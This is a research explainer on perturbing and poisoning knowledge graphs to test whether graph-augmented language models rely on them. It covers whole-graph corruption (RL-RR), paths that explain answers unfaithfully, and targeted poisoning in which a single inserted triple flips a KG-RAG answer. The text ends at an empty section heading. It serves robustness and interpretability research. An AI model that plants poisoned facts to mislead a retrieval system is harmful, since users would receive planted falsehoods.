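# Adversarial changes to knowledge graphs and what they reveal about the language models that use them

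## How language models use knowledge graphs, and what altering the graph can test

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Some language models receive part of such a graph with each question, so that they can answer from recorded facts as well as from their training, and readers can look up the facts behind an answer. These systems are called graph-augmented models, and they differ considerably in how the facts reach the model.

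A correct answer does not show that the graph contributed to it. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A graph may link Paris to France and France to the euro, but the model's training data almost certainly included that fact too, and the answer "euro" would be the same from either source. Knowledge that a model has from training alone is called parametric knowledge.

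Researchers therefore change the graph, keep the question fixed and see whether the answer changes. This change to the graph is called a perturbation, and it counts as poisoning when an attacker makes it to cause wrong answers. The results seem to conflict. Accuracy hardly changed in some experiments where researchers corrupted nearly the whole graph, but in others a few inserted facts turned right answers into wrong ones.

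### Triples, subgraphs and answer paths

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) describe a graph $\mathcal{G}$ by three sets: entities $\mathcal{E}$, relation types $\mathcal{R}$ and triples $\mathcal{T}$. Each triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$ is one fact, made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity.

Take the question "Where does a child likely sit at a desk?" The choices are schoolroom, furniture store, patio, office building and library, and schoolroom is correct. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, point to two triples in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, that support it:

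- (child, AtLocation, classroom)
- (classroom, Synonym, schoolroom)

Together these triples form an answer path, a chain that leads from an entity in the question to the answer. Removing the entities leaves only the relations, AtLocation followed by Synonym, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a relation path in *RAG Safety*. Some systems rely on being able to follow the same relation path from a different starting entity.

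The system gives the model only a subgraph of ConceptNet, selected for the question. In the procedure of Feng and colleagues, software finds the ConceptNet entities mentioned in the question and in one answer choice, adds every entity on a path of two triples between any pair of them, and keeps all the triples among the collected entities. The subgraph for the desk question, which Raman and colleagues reprint in the slides of a 2021 talk, also contains learn, sit and desk, with relations such as CapableOf, UsedFor and Desires.

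When preparing the graph, Feng and colleagues merge relations that have similar meanings, so Synonym is merged into RelatedTo. The subgraph that reaches the network therefore records classroom and schoolroom only as related, and some of the graph's meaning is lost before anyone perturbs it.

### Graphs, question sets and scores

ConceptNet links words and phrases of ordinary language. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) drew its contents from expert-made resources, crowdsourcing and games designed to collect facts. Freebase was a large general store of facts that closed in 2016. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples. Wikidata is a public graph that its users can edit.

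CommonsenseQA has 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) describes how they were made. The researchers took one source concept from ConceptNet and several target concepts that stand in the same relation to it, then had crowd workers write questions that mention the source and single out one target. The questions therefore come from the same graph that the systems later consult. Raman and colleagues note that this makes even a random piece of ConceptNet more likely to overlap with a CommonsenseQA question than with one from OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA has elementary science questions and an "open book" of science facts, and answering the questions also requires common sense beyond the book. Its test set has 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions.

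WebQSP contains factual questions gathered from Google's search suggestions, with answers marked by crowd workers. ComplexWebQuestions, or CWQ, extends it to harder questions. Both use Freebase as their knowledge graph, and answers can be up to four triples away from the entity named in the question.

The answer keys of these two sets are poor. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of samples, which judged 52 of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3% of 300 ComplexWebQuestions examples correct. WebQSP lists "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016, as the current president of Peru. The audit also counted badly posed questions as failures, and its figures are not an upper limit on scores, since systems reach well over 80% on WebQSP. But some of the answers marked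 right in these experiments match a faulty record.

Four measures recur.

- Accuracy is the share of questions that a system gets right. In multiple choice, that means the correct option has the highest score.
- Hits@1 is the share of questions whose top-ranked answer is correct.
- F1 suits questions with several correct answers. If $p$ is the share of the returned answers that are correct and $r$ the share of the correct answers that the system returned, then $F_1 = 2pr/(p+r)$. A system that returns two of four correct answers and nothing else has $p = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and an F1 of about 0.67.
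- Exact match accepts only the wording of the answer key. "Australian dollar" fails where WebQSP has "AUD".

### A text encoder and a graph encoder

In the oldest of the three designs two networks work side by side. A text encoder, such as the language model BERT, turns the question $x$ and one answer choice $y$ into a vector. A graph encoder turns the subgraph for that question and that choice into another vector. A small classifier network takes the two vectors, joined end to end, and outputs a score. In the notation of Raman and colleagues, with $\oplus$ for joining,

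$$S_{(x,y)} = F_{\text{cls}}\big(F_{\text{text}}(x \oplus y) \oplus F_{\text{graph}}(\mathcal{G}_{(x,y)})\big).$$

The system computes this score for every choice and picks the choice with the highest score. For the desk question, that means five strings of text, five subgraphs and five scores. The formula doesn't require the graph vector to affect the score, so the classifier can learn weights that make the vector nearly irrelevant, and the system will still produce an answer.

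MHGRN, the multi-hop graph relation network of Feng and colleagues, is the graph encoder that later perturbation experiments use most instructively. It starts with a vector $x_j$ for each entity $j$, adjusted for whether the entity occurs in the question, in the answer choice or in neither. It then passes messages along every path of up to $K$ triples. Leaving out some padding that keeps the scales comparable, the message that entity $i$ receives over paths of length $k$ is

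$$z_i^k = \sum_{(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i)} \frac{\alpha(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i)}{d_i^k}\; W_{r_k}^k \cdots W_{r_1}^1 \, x_j.$$

Each relation has its own learned matrix $W_r$. To pass a message from child to schoolroom, MHGRN multiplies the vector for child by the matrix for AtLocation and then by the one for RelatedTo. The attention weight $\alpha$ depends on the sequence of relations, the kinds of entity at either end and the text of the question, and $d_i^k$ normalises the weights. MHGRN then combines the messages from paths of different lengths, updates the entity vectors and pools the vectors of the answer entities into the graph vector. The network receives each relation as a number that selects a matrix and doesn't use the relation's name, such as "AtLocation".

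Adding a knowledge graph improves accuracy slightly. With RoBERTa-Large as the text encoder, Feng and colleagues measured 68.7% accuracy on their CommonsenseQA test split without a graph and 71.1% with MHGRN. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.9%.

MHGRN can also output a path as evidence for its answer. It takes the answer entity with the highest pooling weight, then the path length with the highest weight, then the path of that length with the largest $\alpha$. For the desk question, the path would ideally run from child to classroom to schoolroom.

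### Retrieval from an existing graph

In KG-RAG (retrieval-augmented generation with a knowledge graph), a retriever fetches triples from an existing knowledge graph and gives them to a large language model with the question, usually as text in the prompt. Most versions do not use a separate graph encoder.

RoG, the system in *Reasoning on Graphs*, splits retrieval into a plan and a search. Suppose the question is "Who is Alice's child?"

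1. A fine-tuned language model writes relation paths that might lead to the answer, for instance marry_to followed by father_of. RoG keeps the three likeliest.
2. A search starts at Alice and follows those relations wherever the graph has them: from Alice to Bob, from Bob to Charlie.
3. The language model reads the paths it has retrieved and answers "Charlie".

The path exists in the graph but does not prove the answer, since Bob may have had Charlie with someone else. Training does not filter out such paths, because it treats the shortest paths between a question's entity and the correct answer as good plans, regardless of what the relations along them mean.

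The model may also have to choose between answers after retrieval. For a question about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, RoG found two paths through the St. Louis Cardinals with identical relations, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. RoG correctly answered Busch Stadium, but the relations give no reason to prefer it. The choice presumably came from parametric knowledge, or perhaps from the order of the paths in the prompt.

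*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes GCR, a system that prevents a language model from writing a path that is not in the graph. GCR collects all paths of up to two triples that start from the question's entities and stores them in a prefix tree, an index of every sequence that can begin a path. A fine-tuned model then writes a path token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step, GCR leaves a candidate token's probability unchanged if some stored path continues with that token, and otherwise sets it to 0. After completing the path, the model adds a tentative answer without this restriction. GCR produces ten pairs of paths and answers, and a second, general-purpose model such as ChatGPT reads them and chooses the final answer, also without being constrained by the tree.

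GCR with ChatGPT scored 92.6 on WebQSP, compared with 85.7 for RoG. Both scores use "Hit", which counts a question as right if any correct answer appears anywhere in the output. Hit is more lenient than Hits@1, but the RoG paper reports the same 85.7 as Hits@1, so comparisons across papers need care.

### A graph built from documents

GraphRAG uses a graph that a language model builds from documents, rather than a ready-made one. (Some papers also use the name for KG-RAG.) In the version described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), software first cuts the documents into chunks. A language model then lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. In one of the paper's examples, a news item reports that NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016, has just gone public. The model extracts the two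 companies as entities and the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until the stock market listing.

The model inferred that last fact, which the text never quite states. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may go beyond what the text makes explicit. A GraphRAG graph can therefore contain wrong facts even without an attack.

The system then merges entities whose names match exactly and weights each link by how often that relationship occurs. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely linked entities, then divides those into smaller ones, and the language model summarizes every community. When a question arrives, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and rates how helpful it is from 0 to 100. It discards the partial answers rated 0 and writes a final answer from the highest-rated of the rest. This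 method suits broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are. Because the system builds the graph from documents, a person can alter the graph by editing them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Designers of graph-augmented models often present a path from the graph as the explanation of an answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what actually produced the answer. The path from child through classroom to schoolroom is highly plausible, but it is not faithful if the text encoder preferred "schoolroom" without help from the graph.

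When people rate explanations, their ratings measure only whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

The GCR paper uses "faithful" in a narrower sense, to mean that the path exists in the graph. GCR scores 100% by that standard because it can only write paths that are in the graph. When Luo and colleagues removed this restriction, the share of correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions stayed almost the same, but the share of those answers with a real path fell to 48.1%. Asked where the footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote a path that gave Tampa as his birthplace but correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the path cannot have produced that answer.

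*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) instead grades each answer by its origin. An answer that comes entirely from running a query on the graph gets 1, an answer the model chose from the graph's partial results gets 0.5, and an answer from parametric knowledge alone gets 0. GCR's final step would seem to get 0.5. The grade records how the system reached an answer, but a 0.5 doesn't show how much the graph contributed. All such measures are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

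### Two tests

Perturbation offers a way to check use of the graph from outside, and two tests carry most of the weight.

One way to test whether a model uses the meaning of its knowledge graph is to corrupt the graph. Raman and colleagues train a model with the original graph, freeze its weights, alter every triple, and run the same test questions again. If the new graph is very different from the old one and accuracy doesn't drop, the model was probably not using the graph's meaning. They found several such cases and came to doubt that the models they tested reason over their graphs at all.

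The other test is to make a small change to relevant facts. If the answer changes, the model was using those facts, and someone can mislead it. The evidence is strongest when the answer changes to the entity the researchers planted. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding a single triple between Manchester and England can lead a KG-RAG system to answer that the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in the United Kingdom.

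Pham and colleagues combine elements of both by pairing each question with five versions of its graph. They took the questions from an existing set, LC-QuAD 2.0, ran its queries on Wikidata to get the answers and the supporting paths, and put "insufficient information" among the options. Carried over to the desk question, with that option added, the versions might look like this:

| Version | Change to the graph | Answer that follows the graph |
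|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | Schoolroom |
| Broken | Remove (classroom, Synonym, schoolroom) | Insufficient information |
| Similar distractors | Add other kinds of room | Schoolroom |
| Hub distractors | Add entities with very many links, such as "building" | Schoolroom |
| Swapped | Put patio in place of schoolroom | Patio |

Since the question and the options never change, a difference between two rows cannot come from one question being harder than another.

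### Why neither inference is airtight

The model may already know the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a graph on FreebaseQA, another question set for Freebase, and it scored 90.4% by exact match. Luo and colleagues measured 66.8% Hits@1 on WebQSP for ChatGPT alone. Such a model can lose its graph and keep most of its score. It might even rely on the graph when the graph makes sense and fall back on memory when it doesn't, in which case it would appear not to use the graph at all.

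To interpret the effect of altering a graph, we can compare three accuracies for the same language model: $A_0$ with no graph (the no-graph baseline), $A$ with the original graph, and $A'$ with the altered one. If $A$ is barely above $A_0$, the original graph helps little, so we learn little from an $A'$ close to $A$. We learn more when $A$ is well above $A_0$ and $A'$ stays near $A$. An $A'$ below $A_0$ is evidence that the model uses its graph, because a model that ignored it would not do worse with a bad one. For example, RoG's F1 on WebQSP was 70.8 with its own paths, 49.7 with none and 35.2 with random paths. On ComplexWebQuestions, however, its F1 was slightly higher with random paths than with none, 37.6 against 33.8.

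Other triples may carry the same fact. To answer who Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Deleting a triple that records the marriage directly would not have blocked that route. Such routes are a problem for erasure tests, which delete whatever an explanation names and check whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Two paths to the same answer break that assumption, because deleting only one of them leaves the answer unchanged even though the model may depend on having at least one.

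A heavily altered graph can still contain clues to the correct answer. Replacing every relation name in the desk subgraph with a wrong one still leaves "child" connected to "schoolroom" in two steps. If "patio" has no such connection, the pattern of links alone favours "schoolroom", the correct choice. Spurious graph evidence is a feature that influences the answer without being a sound reason for it, and a model that relies on it will perform just as well under many perturbations.

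The graph may also have helped only during training, by shaping the weights of the text encoder or the classifier. Raman and colleagues trained BERT with MHGRN and then, at test time, replaced the graph vector with zeros. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 62.0% for the model that never had a graph, 68.0% with the original graph and 66.4% with the zeros. Most of the gain remained without any graph information at test time, so a badly damaged graph could hardly have lowered accuracy much on this set. On CommonsenseQA, the zeros gave 54.0%, close to the 53.4% without a graph and well below the 57.2% with one. Help during training could therefore explain most of the gain on OpenBookQA but little of it on CommonsenseQA.

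When altering the graph flips the model's answer, the cause can be unclear. The model may have copied a prominent new name from the prompt without following any chain of relations, so a careful experiment also adds an irrelevant triple of the same length and checks that the answer stays the same. A new triple can also change which other triples the retriever fetches. The language model may then process its prompt just as it did before but give a different answer because the prompt has changed. Conversely, a planted triple that has no effect may never have reached the model.

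## Corrupting the whole graph while accuracy holds

Attackers of graph-based systems usually look for the smallest change that does the most damage. Raman and colleagues instead looked for the largest changes to a graph that still let the model answer well. They were testing the common assumption that graph-augmented models answer by following meaningful chains of entities and relations, and that these chains are why a graph improves accuracy. If that is right, a model given a nonsensical graph should lose whatever accuracy it gained from the original.

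They froze each trained model so it could not adapt to the changes. They then made as many changes to ConceptNet as it has triples and averaged the test accuracy over three runs.

The experiment covered two graph encoders, MHGRN and a simpler one called a relation network (RN), each paired with the text encoder BERT-Base. The basic RN that Feng and colleagues describe takes every triple that leads directly from an entity in the question to an entity in the answer choice. For each triple, it joins the vectors for the first entity, the relation and the second entity, and passes the result through a small network. It then pools the outputs into one graph vector. Raman and colleagues used a version that gives some paths more weight than others when pooling. MHGRN looks up a matrix for each relation and RN looks up a vector, so a wrong relation changes the calculation in both.

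### Four simple corruptions

Four of the five methods follow a fixed rule. Here is what each would do to the triple (child, AtLocation, classroom).

- Relation swapping picks two triples at random and exchanges their relations. If the other relation is UsedFor, the graph now has (child, UsedFor, classroom).
- Relation replacement picks a triple at random and gives it the relation that a scoring network rates least likely for those two entities.
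- Edge rewiring keeps "child" and AtLocation but replaces "classroom" with some entity that had no link to "child".
- Edge deletion removes triples until only ten remain in the entire graph.

Swapping and replacement keep the same entities linked and change only the relations between them. Swapping also preserves how often each relation occurs, and if the two triples have the same relation, it leaves the graph unchanged. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that an altered fact may not be false, or even new, so they also measured how much each altered graph differed from the original.

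### A corruption that learns from the model's answers

The fifth method, RL-RR, also replaces relations, but a program learns by trial which replacements to make (the name stands for relation replacement by reinforcement learning). Its aim is a graph that looks as unlike the original as possible and still produces right answers. Each change has three parts:

1. The program draws an entity at random, with equal chances for all.
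2. It chooses one of that entity's triples.
3. It chooses a new relation for that triple from a shortlist of the $K$ relations that the scoring network rates lowest.

The shortlist makes the graph implausible, so the reward only has to maintain accuracy. For question answering, the reward is higher when the model's probabilities for the answer choices are closer to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true distribution puts all its weight on the correct choice $y^*$, the divergence is $-\log p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the model's probability for that choice. The program therefore earns reward by making the frozen model more confident in right answers.

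Running the model after every change would take a lot of computation, so the program collects a reward only once every $T$ changes, where $T$ can be in the hundreds. Between rewards, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sequence) keeps a running summary of the changes so far. A graph encoder could have summarised the altered graph more directly, but Raman and colleagues thought it made no sense to rely on one because graph encoders were what they were testing. After each reward, the program shuffles the last $T$ changes before learning from them, because their order should not matter.

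The learning method is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to predict the reward that a choice will eventually bring. RL-RR has two predictors. $Q_1$ rates the candidate triples and $Q_2$ rates the candidate relations, and each rating is the inner product of a vector for the candidate and a vector for the running summary. Training moves the two predictions towards these targets:

$$Q_1 \;\to\; \gamma \max Q_2, \qquad Q_2 \;\to\; r + \gamma \max Q_1^{\text{next}}.$$

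Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and $Q_1^{\text{next}}$ is the rating of triples for the following change. A triple gets a high rating if some relation on its shortlist does, and a relation gets a high rating if it brings reward immediately or prepares the graph for later changes that will. During training the program sometimes explores by choosing at random, but when it builds the final graph it always takes the highest-rated option.

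One version of the paper also includes RL-ER, a method that learns to rewire links instead of relabelling them.

### How different are the altered graphs?

Raman and colleagues used three measures of similarity between the original graph and the altered one. The aggregated triple score, or ATS, is about meaning. A scoring network $s_{\mathcal{G}}$, trained on the original graph, estimates how likely a given triple is to belong there, and ATS is its average over the $m$ triples $t_1, \dots, t_m$ of the altered graph:

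$$\text{ATS} = \frac{s_{\mathcal{G}}(t_1) + \dots + s_{\mathcal{G}}(t_m)}{m}.$$

SC2D, the similarity in clustering coefficient distribution, compares the structure of the original and altered graphs. An entity's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. To get SC2D, one computes every entity's coefficient within the triples of each relation separately, then averages each entity's coefficients across relations. This gives a vector with one number per entity, $\mathbf{c}_o$ for the original graph and $\mathbf{c}_p$ for the altered one. SD2, the similarity in degree distribution, does the same with each entity's number of links.

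Both structural measures then turn the distance $d$ between the two vectors into a similarity:

$$f = 1 - \frac{d}{d+1} = \frac{1}{1+d}, \qquad d = \lVert \mathbf{c}_o - \mathbf{c}_p \rVert_2 .$$

In the workshop version of the paper, Raman and colleagues write the reciprocal directly, with a small constant in place of the 1.

This formula has an awkward property. The distance adds up squared differences over all entities, so it grows with the size of the graph. If the typical (root-mean-square) change per entity is $\delta$ and there are $n$ entities, then $d = \delta\sqrt{n}$ and

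$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \delta\sqrt{n}}.$$

If every coefficient changes by 0.01, the similarity is 0.5 with ten thousand entities and 0.09 with a million, although each entity's surroundings have changed by the same amount. SC2D and SD2 therefore fall towards zero as the graph grows, unless the typical change per entity shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a value near zero is weak evidence of a drastic change.

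These are the scores that the altered graphs received in the MHGRN runs on CommonsenseQA:

| Change | ATS | SC2D | SD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.940 | – | – |
| Relation swapping | 0.831 | 0.168 | 0.0062 |
| Relation replacement | 0.329 | 0.100 | 0.0017 |
| Edge rewiring | 0.505 | 0.131 | 0.0023 |
| Edge deletion | 0.933 | 0.144 | 0.0020 |
| RL-RR | 0.314 | 0.101 | 0.0018 |

The edge deletion row is the best check on these measures because deletion has an obvious effect, removing nearly all the triples. ATS barely changes because the ten surviving triples are genuine and their average score is about as high as before. Raman and colleagues point this out and give it as the reason for adding the structural measures. ATS is like the precision part of F1 without the recall part.

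The structural measures also handle deletion poorly. A graph of ten triples has almost no triangles, so its clustering vector is close to zero, and an SC2D of 0.144 puts the original graph at a distance of about 5.9 from an empty one. Relation replacement leaves every link in place but gives a distance of 9, so relabelling the graph counts as a bigger structural change than erasing it by this measure. This is probably because the coefficients are specific to each relation. If the lowest-rated relation is often the same one, the relabelled triples concentrate in a few relations and form new triangles there.

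Relation replacement and RL-RR both choose relations that get low scores from the network that also computes ATS, so their low ATS is not an independent finding either. Relation replacement picks the lowest-scoring relation for each triple, so no other relabelling should score lower, yet RL-RR scores slightly lower. This may be because relation replacement draws triples at random and left some unchanged.

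The graphs were still damaged. A graph whose average triple scores 0.31 instead of 0.94 contains a lot of nonsense, and the definitions of rewiring and deletion leave little doubt that they damage a graph too. But the numbers can't support fine comparisons such as "RL-RR changed the graph more than edge deletion".

### Accuracy on the two question sets

The table shows test accuracy in per cent when every triple was eligible to be altered. "No graph" is a model trained and tested without a graph.

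| Graph at test time | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relation swapping | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relation replacement | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| Edge deletion | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
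| RL-RR | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |

Raman and colleagues interpret this as a general failure to use the graph. They argue that a model is probably relying on the graph in an unfaithful way if its accuracy holds, or even improves, when the whole graph is corrupted. But the results on the two question sets differ so much that they need separate treatment. The difference is easy to miss because none of the drops in accuracy looks large. Relation swapping, for example, lowers MHGRN's accuracy by less than four points, from 57.21 to 53.42.

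The right measure is the share of the graph's original benefit that survives corruption, which is $(A' - A_0)/(A - A_0)$ in the notation introduced earlier. For MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, the benefit is 3.80 points. Relation swapping keeps 0.01 points, almost none of it, and RL-RR keeps 2.11 points, or 56%. For RN, RL-RR keeps 52%. On OpenBookQA, the benefit for MHGRN is 6.00 points, and the five methods keep between 83% and 95% of it.

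### CommonsenseQA: the simple corruptions erase the benefit

On CommonsenseQA, all four simple methods reduce both models' accuracy to that of a model without a graph, or lower, as one would expect if the models were using their graphs. Some accuracy remains only because BERT can answer half of these questions by itself.

Relation swapping is the most informative of the four because it keeps every link and every relation's frequency, changing only which relation labels which link. That change alone eliminated MHGRN's advantage. It would not have affected a model that only counted links, a possibility that later experiments test directly.

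The damage also grows as more of the graph is altered. In the workshop version, Raman and colleagues gradually increased the share of altered triples and found that relation replacement eliminated MHGRN's benefit from the graph at 60%, whereas swapping did so only at 100%. Replacement always picks an implausible relation and swapping often doesn't, so a model that is sensitive to relations should lose its benefit sooner under replacement.

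Edge deletion left MHGRN at 51.00%, 2.4 points worse than having no graph. A score below the no-graph baseline is a sign that the model uses the graph. With the same text encoder, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.87 points without a graph and 0.82 with MHGRN. The 2.4-point gap is outside this usual variation, and the 6.2-point fall from the original graph is well outside it. Differences of about one point between the simple methods are not worth interpreting, especially as four of their eight averages on this set are exactly 53.42, an odd coincidence for averages over several runs.

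The drop under the simple corruptions shows that the relations matter on this set, but not that the models reason as a person would. Both encoders compute with the relations, so wrong relations will disturb them whatever they have learned to do with the right ones. For example, MHGRN might have learned that a certain sequence of relations tends to lead to correct choices in CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet relations. Swapping relations would disrupt that learned pattern as thoroughly as it would disrupt sound reasoning.

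### What RL-RR may be writing into the graph

RL-RR is the main support for the stronger claim. Of the five methods, it produces the graphs with the lowest ATS and is the only one that keeps a good part of the benefit on CommonsenseQA. Raman and colleagues report that the learned methods' advantage over the simple ones is statistically significant in a t-test with three runs per model.

The reward-based search and relation replacement both keep all the links and relabel them with relations that the scoring network rates as very unlikely. Their scores on all three similarity measures are nearly the same, yet MHGRN gets 55.52% with the graph from the search and 52.22% with the one from relation replacement. The important difference between the methods is the reward, so the 3.3 points presumably come from selecting, among the wrong relations, the ones that help the model reach the right answer.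 This selection could not raise accuracy if the model's answers did not depend on the relations.

This suggests a different account of RL-RR, in which many changes together can add useful signals to the graph that only the frozen model responds to. If putting another relation's matrix between "child" and "classroom" happens to raise the score of "schoolroom", the program earns reward for it, even though the new relation may well look absurd to a person. Raman and colleagues come close to this account when they conclude that the altered graphs capture more than random noise, "although the information they capture may not be readable or usable by humans".

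The seriousness of this depends on which questions supplied the reward. If they were the test questions, RL-RR could have fitted the graph to the answers it was later scored on, and the 55.52% would be little evidence of accuracy on other questions. If they came from a separate set, the program must have found relabellings that help more generally. For the recommender systems described below, the paper specifies accuracy on validation data. For question answering, it gives the reward formula but does not state which split the questions came from.

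Even with a clean split, RL-RR shows only that some graph looks like nonsense to people and works fairly well for the model. MHGRN's good answers therefore don't guarantee a meaningful graph, but this doesn't show that MHGRN ignores the meaning of a normal one. Similarly, a search can produce a pattern of static that an image classifier labels "dog" with high confidence. That is a real flaw, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the shape of the animal in ordinary photographs. The simple corruptions are better evidence of whether MHGRN uses the meaning of a normal graph, because nobody selected them for their results.

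RL-ER fits this account. It rewires links rather than relabelling them, and it learns from the model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, MHGRN reached 55.05% accuracy with a graph rewired by RL-ER, against 52.22% with one rewired at random.

### OpenBookQA: an almost empty graph is enough

On OpenBookQA, none of the five methods lowers accuracy much, including the one that deletes all but ten of ConceptNet's triples. After that deletion, nearly every question gets a subgraph with no triples. MHGRN still scored 67.60%, compared with 68.00% for the full graph, a difference of two questions. RN scored 66.80% with both the full graph and the almost empty one.

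This makes the other results on OpenBookQA hard to use as evidence about meaning. If removing the triples barely lowers accuracy, corrupting them can't lower it much either, and we learn no more from RL-RR's 67.70% than from deletion. The same goes for cases where an altered graph did better than the original. RN's rise from 66.80% to 67.30% under RL-RR amounts to two or three questions.

If the triples are not needed at test time, the benefit of five or six points most likely comes from training. Feng and colleagues train the graph encoder and the text encoder together, so the presence of a graph changes what the text encoder learns, and those weights remain when the graph is removed. The earlier test supports this, since MHGRN kept 4.4 points of its 6-point benefit with a graph vector of zeros. Raman and colleagues ran two more controls of this kind and tested both models on all three.

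| Control at test time | RN, CommonsenseQA | MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | RN, OpenBookQA | MHGRN, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |
| Graph vector replaced by random numbers | 52.60 | 52.48 | 64.75 | 65.90 |
| Entity and relation vectors replaced by random numbers | 53.02 | 54.03 | 64.45 | 64.85 |

On CommonsenseQA, all the controls score within about a point of the model without a graph, which confirms that the graph's benefit there comes from its use at test time. On OpenBookQA, they all score well above that model, even though the graph vector carries no usable information. Some of that margin may be unrelated to the content of ConceptNet, since a second encoder also adds weights and changes the course of training, and either could help on a small set of questions.

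An almost empty graph did better on OpenBookQA than a vector of zeros, by 1.2 points for MHGRN and 2.0 for RN. These are small margins, but there is a plausible mechanism for them. Deleting triples doesn't delete entities. In MHGRN, the final vector of an entity $i$ is

$$h_i' = \sigma(V h_i + V' z_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the entity's own starting vector, $z_i$ is the sum of the messages that reach it, $V$ and $V'$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. With no triples there are no messages, so $z_i$ disappears, but $h_i$ remains. The encoder still passes on which entities the answer choice mentions. RN has nothing left to pool in that case. It may simply have met many subgraphs without a direct triple during training, so that its classifier can handle an empty one better than a string of zeros it has never seen.

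On OpenBookQA, even the almost empty graph does better than random vectors, although it contains hardly any information. Random vectors may do worse only because they are unlike anything the classifier received in training. This weakens Raman and colleagues' inference that altered graphs must contain useful information because they do better than random vectors, though the inference is reasonable for RL-RR on CommonsenseQA.

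### People's ratings of the explanation paths

Besides accuracy, Raman and colleagues tested whether people find the paths that MHGRN offers as explanations meaningful. They sampled 30 test questions from each question set, all of which MHGRN had answered correctly, and took the path with the highest attention weight for every answer choice. They did this for both the original graph and the RL-RR graph. Three people rated each path for readability (whether it made sense) and usability (whether it was relevant to the question and the answer), and the majority vote decided each rating.

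One set of average scores was around 0.1 in every condition. The other was 0.720 for the original graph and 0.706 for the RL-RR graph on CommonsenseQA, and 0.714 and 0.397 respectively on OpenBookQA. The workshop version of the paper, by Raman and colleagues, labels the high scores usability, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the low ones readability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conference version reverses the labels. The conference labels are more plausible, since people would be unlikely to find a path relevant if they couldn't make sense of it.

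On that reading, corruption made the paths much less readable on OpenBookQA and left them about as readable on CommonsenseQA. Raman and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet, some of which remains after the graph is corrupted. More surprisingly, usability was only about 0.1 for the original graph, so even with true facts, the paths that MHGRN weighted most were of little use to the people who read them. This is partly because the raters saw a path for every answer choice, and most choices are wrong.

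The raters did not agree well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another version of the paper describes a smaller study with ten questions and five raters, whose kappa was slightly above 0.31. In that study, the RL-RR graph lowered readability from 0.580 to 0.452 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.711 to 0.418 on OpenBookQA, and usefulness also fell on both sets. These changes are in the same direction as in the larger study, but the drop on CommonsenseQA is clear only in the smaller one.

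Raman and colleagues also checked their similarity measures against the ratings and found correlations of 0.845 for ATS and 0.932 for each of the other two. These figures deserve little weight because they rest on a handful of averages, and because two versions of the paper report the same three correlations for two different sets of ratings.

The human study concerns only plausibility. If a path from the RL-RR graph reads as nonsense, that confirms the graph is corrupt. If MHGRN still answers correctly, then a correct answer is not evidence of a good explanation, as Raman and colleagues rightly insist.

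### Recommender systems

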